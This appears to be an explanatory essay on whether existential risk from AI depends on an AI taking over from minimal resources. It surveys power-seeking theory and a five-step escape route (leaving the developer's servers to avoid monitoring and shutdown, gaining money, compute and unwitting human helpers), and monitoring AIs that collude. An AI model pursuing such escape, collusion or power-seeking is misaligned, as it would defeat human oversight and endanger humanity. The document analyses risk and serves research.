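# Does existential risk from AI depend on an AI being able to take over the world from minimal resources?

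## The question and its terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently cut off from most of what humanity could have become. Researchers who take this possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen. In one well-known scenario, a lone AI starts with a little computing power and an internet connection, acquires money, helpers and weapons, and ends up controlling the world. Other scenarios begin much later, after people have already put AIs to work in companies, governments and armies. In still others, no AI attempts a takeover, but people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them, until the loss is irreversible.

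Finding the story of the lone AI far-fetched is a reason to dismiss existential risk from AI only if the other routes to catastrophe depend on that story too. Checking whether they do requires specifying what the story assumes, because everyday talk of "AI takeover" combines several separate assumptions.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets close to the productivity and control over nature it could have reached. In flawed realization, it reaches that level, but in a way that is "dismally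 and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches that level with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

The word "potential" is ambiguous. A future tyrant could in principle choose to step down, so in one sense no tyranny destroys humanity's potential. Defining catastrophe as a large drop in the expected value of the future avoids this problem, but then learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as a catastrophe. Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the competing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. For AI takeover, the differences between these definitions matter little. Human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, and so does any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential.

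People disagree about whether a world in which humans survive but AIs rule counts as an existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as one. He grants that someone could disagree if they were optimistic about what the AIs would do with the world, perhaps because they expect all very intelligent minds to converge on good objectives. Carlsmith doubts that minds converge this way, since a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He specifies "unintended" because humanity might one day knowingly decide to share power with AIs.

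Losing power can also mean different things. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination, where AIs wield illegitimate power over what people do, from incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build decent lives (for example, to get food and shelter or form social ties). Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilization, which could happen even if people lived comfortably. "Takeover" implies at least that one or more AIs seize control of the world against human wishes and that people cannot take it back.

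### Misaligned AI and the usefulness of power

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A system built to make money on the stock market that misjudges a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, because it is still pursuing the intended goal. Carlsmith compares misaligned behavior to an employee stealing from the company, not to one giving a bad presentation.

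Rose Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes two ways in which training can produce such goals. In specification gaming, the system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from the one they intended. OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and the agent drove in circles because that scored more points than finishing the race. In goal misgeneralization, the learned goal matches the intended one throughout training but leads to different behavior afterwards. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

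Neither agent threatened anyone. For a wrong goal to lead to a takeover, the AI also needs a reason to seek power, and Bostrom (2012) gave the standard one in *The Superintelligent Will*, as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. An AI needs no malice to pursue these, because extra money and computers usually help with whatever it is trying to do, and it can't continue once someone has switched it off.

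Carlsmith argues that most people never try to rule the world because of how much it would demand of them, even though power would be useful to them. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, but hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) thinks that showing power would help with many goals does not show that many agents would actually pursue it, much less that they would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only this last claim, which Thorstad labels "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", supports a forecast of existential catastrophe. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter.

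Several researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, models an agent that moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, V\* is the value of the best policy starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Suppose the possible futures from state A include a relabeled copy of those from state B. Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states then make A the more powerful as make B so. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so nearly any alternative offers more. On most shufflings, agents do better by staying on.

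Thorstad has two main replies. The first is that power in this sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is also useful to an agent with a benign goal, such as saving the whales. The second is that the theorem proves too much. If the shutdown state were replaced with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent could enter but never leave, the same theorem would imply that most agents would enter it. So either the danger is very easy to fix, or counting reward functions is a poor guide to what agents do.

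Christian Tarsney makes the idea more general in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). In the paper, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to pick the more powerful position as the less powerful one. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked this way. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome and face equal odds of the other three, while a second might let it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, which guarantees an outcome it likes, where the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We therefore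 can't tell which position offers more of the power an agent would want without knowing something about its goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will, which no agent of this kind would rank below anything else. So Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and rather little about AIs in a world with many other agents, where seizing power is risky and nobody can get all of it. Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical, and argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that random desires produce only certain biases, such as a preference for leaving less to chance.

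All of these results concern agents whose goals are unknown or random, but developers do not choose goals at random. The results support the claim that AIs have an incentive to seek power. The strength of that incentive depends on an AI's goals and on what it can reach, which depends partly on its starting position.

### The ladder of starting points

An AI's starting resources are of five kinds: computing power, money, human helpers, legal authority (the standing to sign contracts or give orders that others will follow) and control of machines such as factories, laboratories and weapons. Having one can make another easier to get or less necessary. Carlsmith notes that extra computing power lets an AI run more copies of itself or train new systems, that money buys human labor, and that automated factories let an AI do without human workers. He also says that how much money an AI can get depends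 on its starting position, its abilities and the opposition it meets.

Four starting points, in rising order, cover most of the scenarios that people discuss.

| Starting point | Computing power | Money | Human helpers | Legal authority | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy on one rented server | One server, while someone pays for it | Almost none | None | None | None |
| A model confined to a developer's cluster | Large, but staff allot it | None | Staff who use and monitor it | None | None |
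| A model running much of a company's research | Large, and the model directs much of it | Part of a research budget | Staff who act on its results | Some, by delegation | Perhaps laboratory equipment |
| AIs throughout the economy and armed forces | Much of the world's supply | The accounts of the bodies they run | Workforces and officials | Wide, by delegation | Factories, vehicles, weapons |

A takeover from minimal resources starts at the rented server, where the AI has very little and must acquire the rest itself. A takeover from a granted position starts in the bottom row of the table, where people have already placed large numbers of AIs in companies, governments, armies or infrastructure. An AI's place on the ladder depends on what people had given it when it first began to seek power against their wishes. An AI that starts on a rented server and later persuades people to give it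 command of an army therefore still counts as starting from minimal resources.

Ability is not one of the five headings, so a brilliant AI on a single server has minimal resources, while a mediocre one that controls a power grid does not. More resources can make up for less ability, though, and vice versa. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs about as capable as people would be dangerous. His argument depends on AIs existing in huge numbers, which takes a great many computers, whereas a lone AI on one server has only its ability to work with.

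### Hard cases

A model that controls a leading laboratory's whole cluster arguably has much more than minimal resources, even though it has no bank account, army or vote and its holdings look tiny next to the rest of the world's. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can copy a trained model onto as many computers as they have, so a new model already amounts to a small civilization of minds. On that description, the cluster is a large workforce, and a scenario that starts with a model in control of it skips the stage at which the AI must get its first large resource.

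Running on the cluster is different from controlling it. Staff allot the hardware and can switch it off, so a model answering queries there would have to take control from them, and the attempt might fail. But by training and running the model on the cluster, the developer brings it within reach of all that hardware, even without deciding to release it.

A willing human helper is harder to classify, because people differ so much in what they bring. If the AI begins alone and then pays, persuades or blackmails a stranger into helping, the stranger is something it acquired, and the takeover still counts as one from minimal resources. If a sympathizer is there from the outset and contributes a credit card and a rented server, the AI has one helper more than the strict case allows, but its starting resources are still close to minimal. An AI that starts with the help of a general, or of a head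 of security at an AI company, has more to begin with, because it can draw on that person's authority. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how small groups might use AI to seize power, points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

Whether this counts as an AI takeover also depends on who ends up in power. If the general uses the AI to take power and keeps it, that is a human coup, which may be a disaster but is not an AI takeover. If the AI then removes the general, it has taken over from the position the general gave it.

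### Speed, numbers and deaths

Even if a lone AI starts with minimal resources, its takeover need not be sudden, the work of a single mind, or fatal to everyone, though people often picture it that way.

An AI on a rented server might spend years earning money and building alliances before moving against anyone, while AIs that already operated a country's weapons could act in an afternoon. Carlsmith separates five ideas that discussions of AI "take-off" often treat as one: fast progress, progress that breaks with past trends, one actor pulling far ahead, feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI development, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. He thinks serious risk can arise without any of them.

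An AI that starts as one copy can become thousands once it gets access to more computers. Many AIs could also take over without any one of them ending up in charge. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are disempowered even though no single human or institution rules the world.

How many people a takeover would kill is a separate question. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimates the death toll, assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over. Greenblatt expects a large fraction of people to die but thinks literal extinction is unlikely, and calls the topic very speculative. Under the definition above, a takeover that killed nobody could still be an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential.

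### Decisive strategic advantage and global vulnerability

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination." The term describes what an actor can do at a given moment, whatever the actor started with. In the lone-AI scenario, the AI starts on a server and has to acquire everything it needs for such an advantage. AIs that people have placed throughout an army and an economy may jointly hold one before any of them has broken a rule.

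In a later essay, part of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. Carlsmith does not think this is obvious, because the world would by then differ from today's. Slightly weaker AIs would already be in use, some of them guarding the new system, and rival projects would have strong systems of their own.

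Carlsmith therefore treats the single dominant AI as the extreme case of a global vulnerability condition. Humanity is in a vulnerability condition when it keeps its power only because AIs do not seek it, or because people are actively and successfully preventing them from getting it. The condition is global when there would be a real chance of humanity losing all control if AIs sought power and people failed to stop them. A model that could tamper with its own training, but could not escape or gain power outside the laboratory, creates only a local vulnerability.

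Such conditions vary in three ways, one of which is how easy power-seeking is. Power-seeking is easy when an attempt would very probably succeed, and non-easy when it has a real chance of success but could well fail. Someone thinking of robbing the local drugstore might get away with it, but has to consider the chance of getting caught. An AI facing non-easy power-seeking likewise has to consider that it might fail, and whether the attempt is worth it depends on the AI's other options and motives.

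Power-seeking is unilateral when one AI could disempower humanity alone, and multilateral when doing so would take several AIs. Carlsmith suggests counting each running copy of a model as a separate AI. Copies are more likely than different models to share goals, but they still might not cooperate, because each could seek power for itself and people can monitor the messages between them.

Multilateral power-seeking is coordinated if an AI assigned to monitor another recognizes a dangerous action and approves it anyway. It is uncoordinated if one company's model goes rogue, people turn to a second company's model for help, and that model also goes rogue, for its own reasons.

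Scenarios with several AIs need extra justification. All the AIs needed for the takeover have to be misaligned, which is more likely if their developers used similar training methods. A coordinated takeover also requires that the AIs can make a deal with each other and that they prefer it to a deal with humans, even though partners with different goals have to split the gains. An uncoordinated takeover requires failures so close together that people cannot repair the first before the next begins.

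Even so, Carlsmith expects several AIs to be the harder problem. The best hope of containing one superintelligent AI is a great deal of skilled work by other powerful AIs, and relying on that work leaves people exposed to those AIs too. Overall, Carlsmith thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to some kind of global vulnerability condition. AIs at any point on the ladder can put humanity in such a condition if they are capable enough given the resources they hold, so it does not require a lone AI on a rented server.

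This leaves two questions. The first is whether serious existential risk would remain, from AIs that people have empowered or from a gradual loss of control, if no AI could ever take over the world from minimal resources, such as a rented server. The second concerns the rules for AI laboratories. If such a takeover is possible, the danger doesn't depend on anyone giving a model money or authority. It could begin while a newly trained model is still inside the company that built it, before any rule tied to public release applies.

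## The argument that an AI could take over from almost nothing

An AI that starts on one rented server has to get everything else it needs from a world that people run. The argument that it could do so has five steps:

1. The AI gets free of its developer's computers, so the developer can no longer watch it or switch it off.
2. It earns or steals money.
3. It obtains more computing power, and uses it to run copies of itself or to build a more capable successor.
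4. It recruits people, who may not know whom they are working for.
5. It gains technology or leverage that no government can resist.

Steps two to four each make the others easier. The AI can use money to rent servers and run more copies of itself, the copies can earn more money, and people can sign leases and handle objects. If the five steps were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of working, the whole plan would succeed about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But they aren't independent, because an AI clever enough for the last step would probably find the earlier ones easy. The plan's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how capable the AI is when it makes its attempt, and people who defend the argument assume very different levels of ability.

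### A narrow channel to the outside world

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the most extreme version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. He claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", such as an internet connection, could easily gain overwhelming power and stop needing human infrastructure. He thinks a screen of text that people read is probably enough too, because a mind much smarter than its readers could use the text to steer them. If so, the AI could start influencing the world while still confined.

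This view rests partly on how fast machines can learn. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also expects a smarter mind to need less evidence than people do. Each yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so twenty ideal observations could pick out one possibility from a million. Human performance is far below that theoretical limit.

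His example of the last step is nanotechnology. The AI pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to help make the first molecular machines. Those machines build others, and eventually everyone on Earth dies at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a forecast of what it would do. He recalls critics objecting that even a superintelligence would need computers the size of planets to work out how proteins fold, and says he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

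AlphaZero is good evidence that human ability isn't an upper limit for AI. It is weaker evidence about how fast an AI could learn to build things or manage people, because Go has fixed rules that the program knew from the start, and the program could play as many practice games as it needed. Nobody can give an AI the complete rules of cell biology or international politics, so it couldn't practice them in the same way.

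Even people who reject Yudkowsky's scenario can accept his conditional claim about a sufficiently intelligent system. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) grants that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what else would exist by then. He argues that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that hides its abilities while it waits for an opening. So before anyone has an AI that can develop nanotechnology, they will have had one that did something slightly less impressive. Christiano also expects AI to improve itself as people improve it, through ordinary research, and to get better at this gradually, with no sharp threshold.

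Christiano argues that by the time an AI could win with nanotechnology, earlier AIs would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human science and engineering. He still sees a good chance that AIs will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he thinks it very unlikely that a single failure will doom a world that still looks like today's.

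### A brain in a box

Steven Byrnes (2025) defends something close to the picture that Christiano rejects in *Foom & Doom 1*. "Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid rise to superintelligence, which Byrnes pictures happening to a "brain in a box in a basement". He doesn't think large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, will ever get that far. He expects researchers to find a different and far more efficient type of learning algorithm, and he cites the human brain as evidence that one exists. The brain's design must be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, yet the same design took people from the savannah to farming, science and rockets.

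He guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about one consumer gaming chip, even for training. That would be a thousandth of the computation developers were using to train language models in 2022. He also guesses that going from the new algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research, whereas the forecast *AI 2027* allows millions. That research would take at most two calendar years, and perhaps only a single training run. The system might become superintelligent while developers were still testing it, before they had a product or were using it much inside the company.

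If Byrnes is right, the third step of the argument requires almost no resources. An AI that needs only a gaming chip can run nearly anywhere, and he expects that the world already has enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. Tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, so monitoring a few giant data centers would help only a little.

One objection is that someone would already have found such an algorithm if it existed, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come years earlier, but he cites exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. His main answer is the human brain, which runs a learning algorithm that researchers have not worked out despite decades of effort and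 billions of dollars.

A second dispute is about what would slow the new algorithm's development. Byrnes argues that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the system do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that the bottleneck would be inefficiency. To match top experts, the first version would need perhaps a thousand times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime. Developers would run it on huge clusters, probably combined with language models, and would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The reader adds that the core of a modern language model took many years to develop, even though it would fit in a thirty-page guide.

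Both sides cite AlphaZero. Byrnes says that it took very little extra work to get from the level of a skilled human to far beyond any human. The reply estimates that the same climb takes 30 to 300 times more computation, and adds that chess and Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range. The brain shows that an efficient algorithm is possible, but not that researchers will find all of it at once.

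### Few AIs and many computers

Karnofsky's argument requires only human-level AIs, not a superintelligence or a new algorithm. In his main scenario people run enormous numbers of these AIs, but he also considers a world that cautiously allows them on only a tiny share of its computers. He uses the researcher Carl Shulman's description of that world, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, finds a few human allies, makes money and rents more servers, until the allies are running a huge number of AIs. Outsiders might mistake the operation for a trading firm that spends heavily on computing.

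The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario are not geniuses, but they make up for it by multiplying. Ten copies that doubled every month would number more than ten million after twenty months. To keep doubling, each copy has to earn more than its server costs. That is plausible while human-level AI is scarce and its work sells at human wages. Once companies are selling the same work from millions of their own AIs, the price should fall toward the cost of the computers, leaving escaped AIs little money to grow. The scenario is therefore much more plausible if AI use is restrained than if it is widespread.

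Some people doubt that any AI could be dangerous before it had grown into something like a civilization. If Anyone Builds It argues that with computers, the hard part is doing a thing at all, and doing it in bulk comes soon after. For just a few years, only the best machines could recognize speech or draw three-dimensional scenes in real time. The site estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. So if an AI needed a million copies to take over, it would probably have them soon after it became smart enough to use them. It could also rely on human industry until it had built its own.

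But those 200,000 copies were running on computers that OpenAI and its partners controlled. The answer works well for an AI that seizes its developer's cluster, or for AIs that people have already deployed widely, but an AI that has escaped to a single server would still have to get the computers to run that many copies.

### Starting far behind the laboratories

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine a company, Alpha, whose AI, Alice, copies itself onto the internet. In the naive version, Alice wins because it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra burden of keeping an AI safe and obedient. But Alpha begins with 100 to 1,000,000 times Alice's resources, so the tax would have to be very large for Alice to end up with much of the world.

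If the company has *K* times the fugitive's resources, and the fugitive's resources double *f* times a year while the company's double *d* times, the fugitive catches up after log₂*K* / (*f* − *d*) years. If the fugitive's resources double four times a year and the company's double twice, closing a hundredfold gap takes a little over three years, and closing a millionfold gap takes about ten. If both grow at the same rate, the fugitive never catches up.

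Xu and Shulman reply that Alice is itself very valuable. If investors come to believe that AGI will eventually produce most of the world's output, the market for it will involve a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and a runaway copy embodies intellectual property worth a non-trivial part of that. The copy might have influence comparable to its value. How much influence it could gain depends on whether buyers can use stolen software without the owner or the police stopping them, and on how many rival companies have software that is just as good.

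The research group EleutherAI has modeled the contest between cooperative and uncooperative AI labor. On the model's central path, about 25 percent of AI labor ends up uncooperative, and small changes lead to a full takeover. Nearly all of today's uncooperative behavior in the model comes from leakage, where development intended to produce cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative AI. Uncooperative AIs spreading by themselves would be an additional source, if that ever became important. The 25 percent figure is therefore mainly a reason for concern about what developers make by accident, and only secondarily about a single AI that escapes.

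An escaped AI doesn't have to overtake the AI labs if it can find a decisive weapon while still far behind them. The argument then depends more on the last step, and on whether anyone can stop it.

### Other AIs as defenders

Christiano expects well-behaved AIs to use up "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Byrnes gives examples: profitable trades that nobody has made, chips that nobody has secured or hacked, and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. Karnofsky's "dry tinder" describes a world full of such opportunities. If capable AIs are already trading in the markets and guarding the servers, a newcomer has far fewer of them to exploit.

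Byrnes replies that a market with no free energy left for a mediocre AI may still hold plenty for a superintelligence. Running mediocre AIs on every chip for five years would not help much, because a superintelligence that came later could outbid or crush them. Adding intermediate generations wouldn't solve the problem either, he argues, because at least one step between generations would still be big enough to give the winner extraordinary power. And if one AI secured every data center in the world to prevent this, that AI would itself have had a decisive strategic advantage.

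This is a good argument if progress comes in a few large steps. If it comes in many small ones, each new model faces rivals and guards that are nearly as capable and have far more computers. So the dispute about defenders is mostly the earlier dispute about jumps. The one difference is that defense also requires the defending AIs to be on our side, and Carlsmith's work on global vulnerability explains why that isn't guaranteed.

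### Thinking and experimenting

Even a brilliant escaped AI that nobody had noticed would still have to turn its ideas into physical things. New technology requires precise manufacturing, particular materials, repeated testing and a lot of know-how that people gain only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and much of that time went on work that faster thinking would not have sped up.

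*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts part of this on its companion site, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The page gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times faster. A research project that spends a third of its time waiting for results has the same limit.

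The page then argues that a clever researcher can wait less. Existing data may contain the answer. Several quick, unreliable tests can replace a slow, reliable one, and a researcher can skip testing which remaining hypothesis is true by building a device that works under all of them. Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, and astronomers did not test Einstein's theory on new data until a 1919 eclipse. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget because researchers kept finding better methods.

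These examples support a weaker conclusion than the scenario needs. The genome project finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and its researchers had large laboratories and no need to hide. Old measurements could settle the choice between relativity and rival theories, but a weapon has to work when someone builds it. The replies make it likely that an AI would need fewer experiments than people do, but they don't show whether it would need few enough for the scenario to work.

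Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very fast once they had automated AI research, but says almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for them to develop nanotechnology or super-bioweapons. Epoch proposes picking one technology, fixing assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AIs, and estimating how long they would take. The only public attempt it knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labor and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. Researchers can test whether current models copy themselves, but there are no good estimates for the fifth step.

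The AI may not need new technology. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that AIs can't rapidly improve themselves, and that they manipulate people no better than the best human con artist. The essay still finds plenty of danger in an AI's speed, memory and planning, though it also assumes that safety research has failed and that someone has given the AI an explicitly destructive goal. It adds that an AI stranded in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. The danger comes from a connected society, where strangers can rent computers almost anonymously and people deal with one another through screens.

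### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases of tiny forces defeating enormous ones with only modest advantages. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later had conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against opponents who had more cannons.

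Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, attributes the conquerors' success to somewhat better technology and to better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. They succeeded even though they fought one another and knew little about the places they invaded. He concludes that a small AI might take over without godlike weapons if it were about as far ahead of its opponents as Cortés was of his.

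The strongest doubts are about how much of this the Spaniards did themselves. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly one percent of his army. According to Macmillan's textbook account *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, historians point to divisions within the empires as well as to boldness, firearms and horses. Smallpox also killed thousands in Tenochtitlán, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic equal weight with military resources and strategy as a cause of the city's fall.

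Kokotajlo responds to the objection about disease by arguing that smallpox reached the capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that Afonso succeeded without any plague. This is only partly convincing, because Afonso sought ports rather than whole empires, and Pizarro arrived during both an epidemic and a civil war. If disease is included, the lesson is that a small group with a moderate advantage can dominate a much larger one in a time of chaos, so a fugitive AI might have to wait for chaos or cause it.

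Cortés's allies fit the argument, because recruiting people is one of its steps. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people and other people who have AI advisers, in which the advisers end up in charge, much as the Spaniards later betrayed the allies who had won the war for them. But Cortés could offer cities that resented Aztec rule a visible army and a common enemy. He also claimed to speak for a powerful king, which Kokotajlo thinks may have been crucial in getting him an audience at all. His guns and ships came from an industry across the ocean that the Aztecs could not reach. An AI on a rented server has no industry beyond its opponents' reach, and they own the computers it runs on.

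## Whether an AI could do without people

An AI depends on people to keep its computers running. Crews operate the power stations, technicians replace broken parts, and factories on several continents make the replacements. An AI that destroyed human society would lose this work and would probably stop running soon afterwards.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objects to Yudkowsky's picture of everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. It argues that if everyone died tomorrow, the AI would not survive either, because it needs people to replace its hardware. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few key companies at each step, and much of the know-how exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

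A clever enough AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but argues that the AI couldn't be confident of its skills without testing them, and that people would spot an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one hiding its goals. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough either, because most people have such hands and still have to learn each trade.

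The argument assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI that didn't might not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to gather power. The argument doesn't rule out an AI that wants to destroy people even if it dies too, as some human murderers do, or one that overestimates its own skills. Its strength also depends on how much of the work people still do when the AI makes its attempt.

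### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI models, proposed a milestone for the point at which this dependence would end. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the machines that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly dropped dead. If the AIs used hardware like today's, they would have to do at least the following without help:

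- maintain the power grid and the data centers, and eventually replace them, by operating swarms of robots
- build and repair those robots
- mine very pure quartz and turn it into silicon wafers
- etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon
- construct new buildings to hold the chips and new power sources to run them
- find other materials and energy sources as the old ones run short, and cope with dangers such as geomagnetic storms and the pollution from their own industry

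The AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same chips for a while by making their software more efficient. Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually.

Cotra's definition depends on both what AIs can do and what people have let them do. If people were still building and repairing the power stations, AIs capable of that work might not get enough robots in place before the grid failed. She doubts that this gap between what AIs can do and what they are used for would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would automate their own work as soon as they could. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

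In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages on the way to AIs doing without people in an industry. At adequacy, machines can just barely produce something with no people involved. At parity, removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would speed things up, as it already does in chess, where giving a strong program a human partner only adds expense and delay. Farming has not even reached adequacy, because combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can produce but would sit idle if everyone stopped farming.

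Cotra thinks AI research may be very close to adequacy, with parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AIs at that level could probably learn mining or chipmaking from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the production of AI, from chip factories to power plants, would then mainly require putting AIs in enough places and building enough robots for them to operate.

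### Robots, know-how and profit

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by several decades about when this last step will happen. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. His median guess is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20 percent.

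Lee's main reason is that physical technology usually spreads slowly even when it works. About six years before the exchange, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunch. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, and suspects a combination of repair work, human labor and thin profit margins. Once a humanoid robot can do what a person can, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce the 100 million or billion cheap, reliable ones needed to replace people.

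Cotra says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. The robots are not very useful yet, and Cotra suspects their software is a bigger problem than their bodies. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful at once, and the remaining question would be how many robots the AIs need.

Lee thinks robot bodies are a problem too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and human hands have many touch sensors to help with this. Durability worries him more. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but says reliability is much harder to forecast. Ten years ago, the software in Waymo's self-driving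 cars handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

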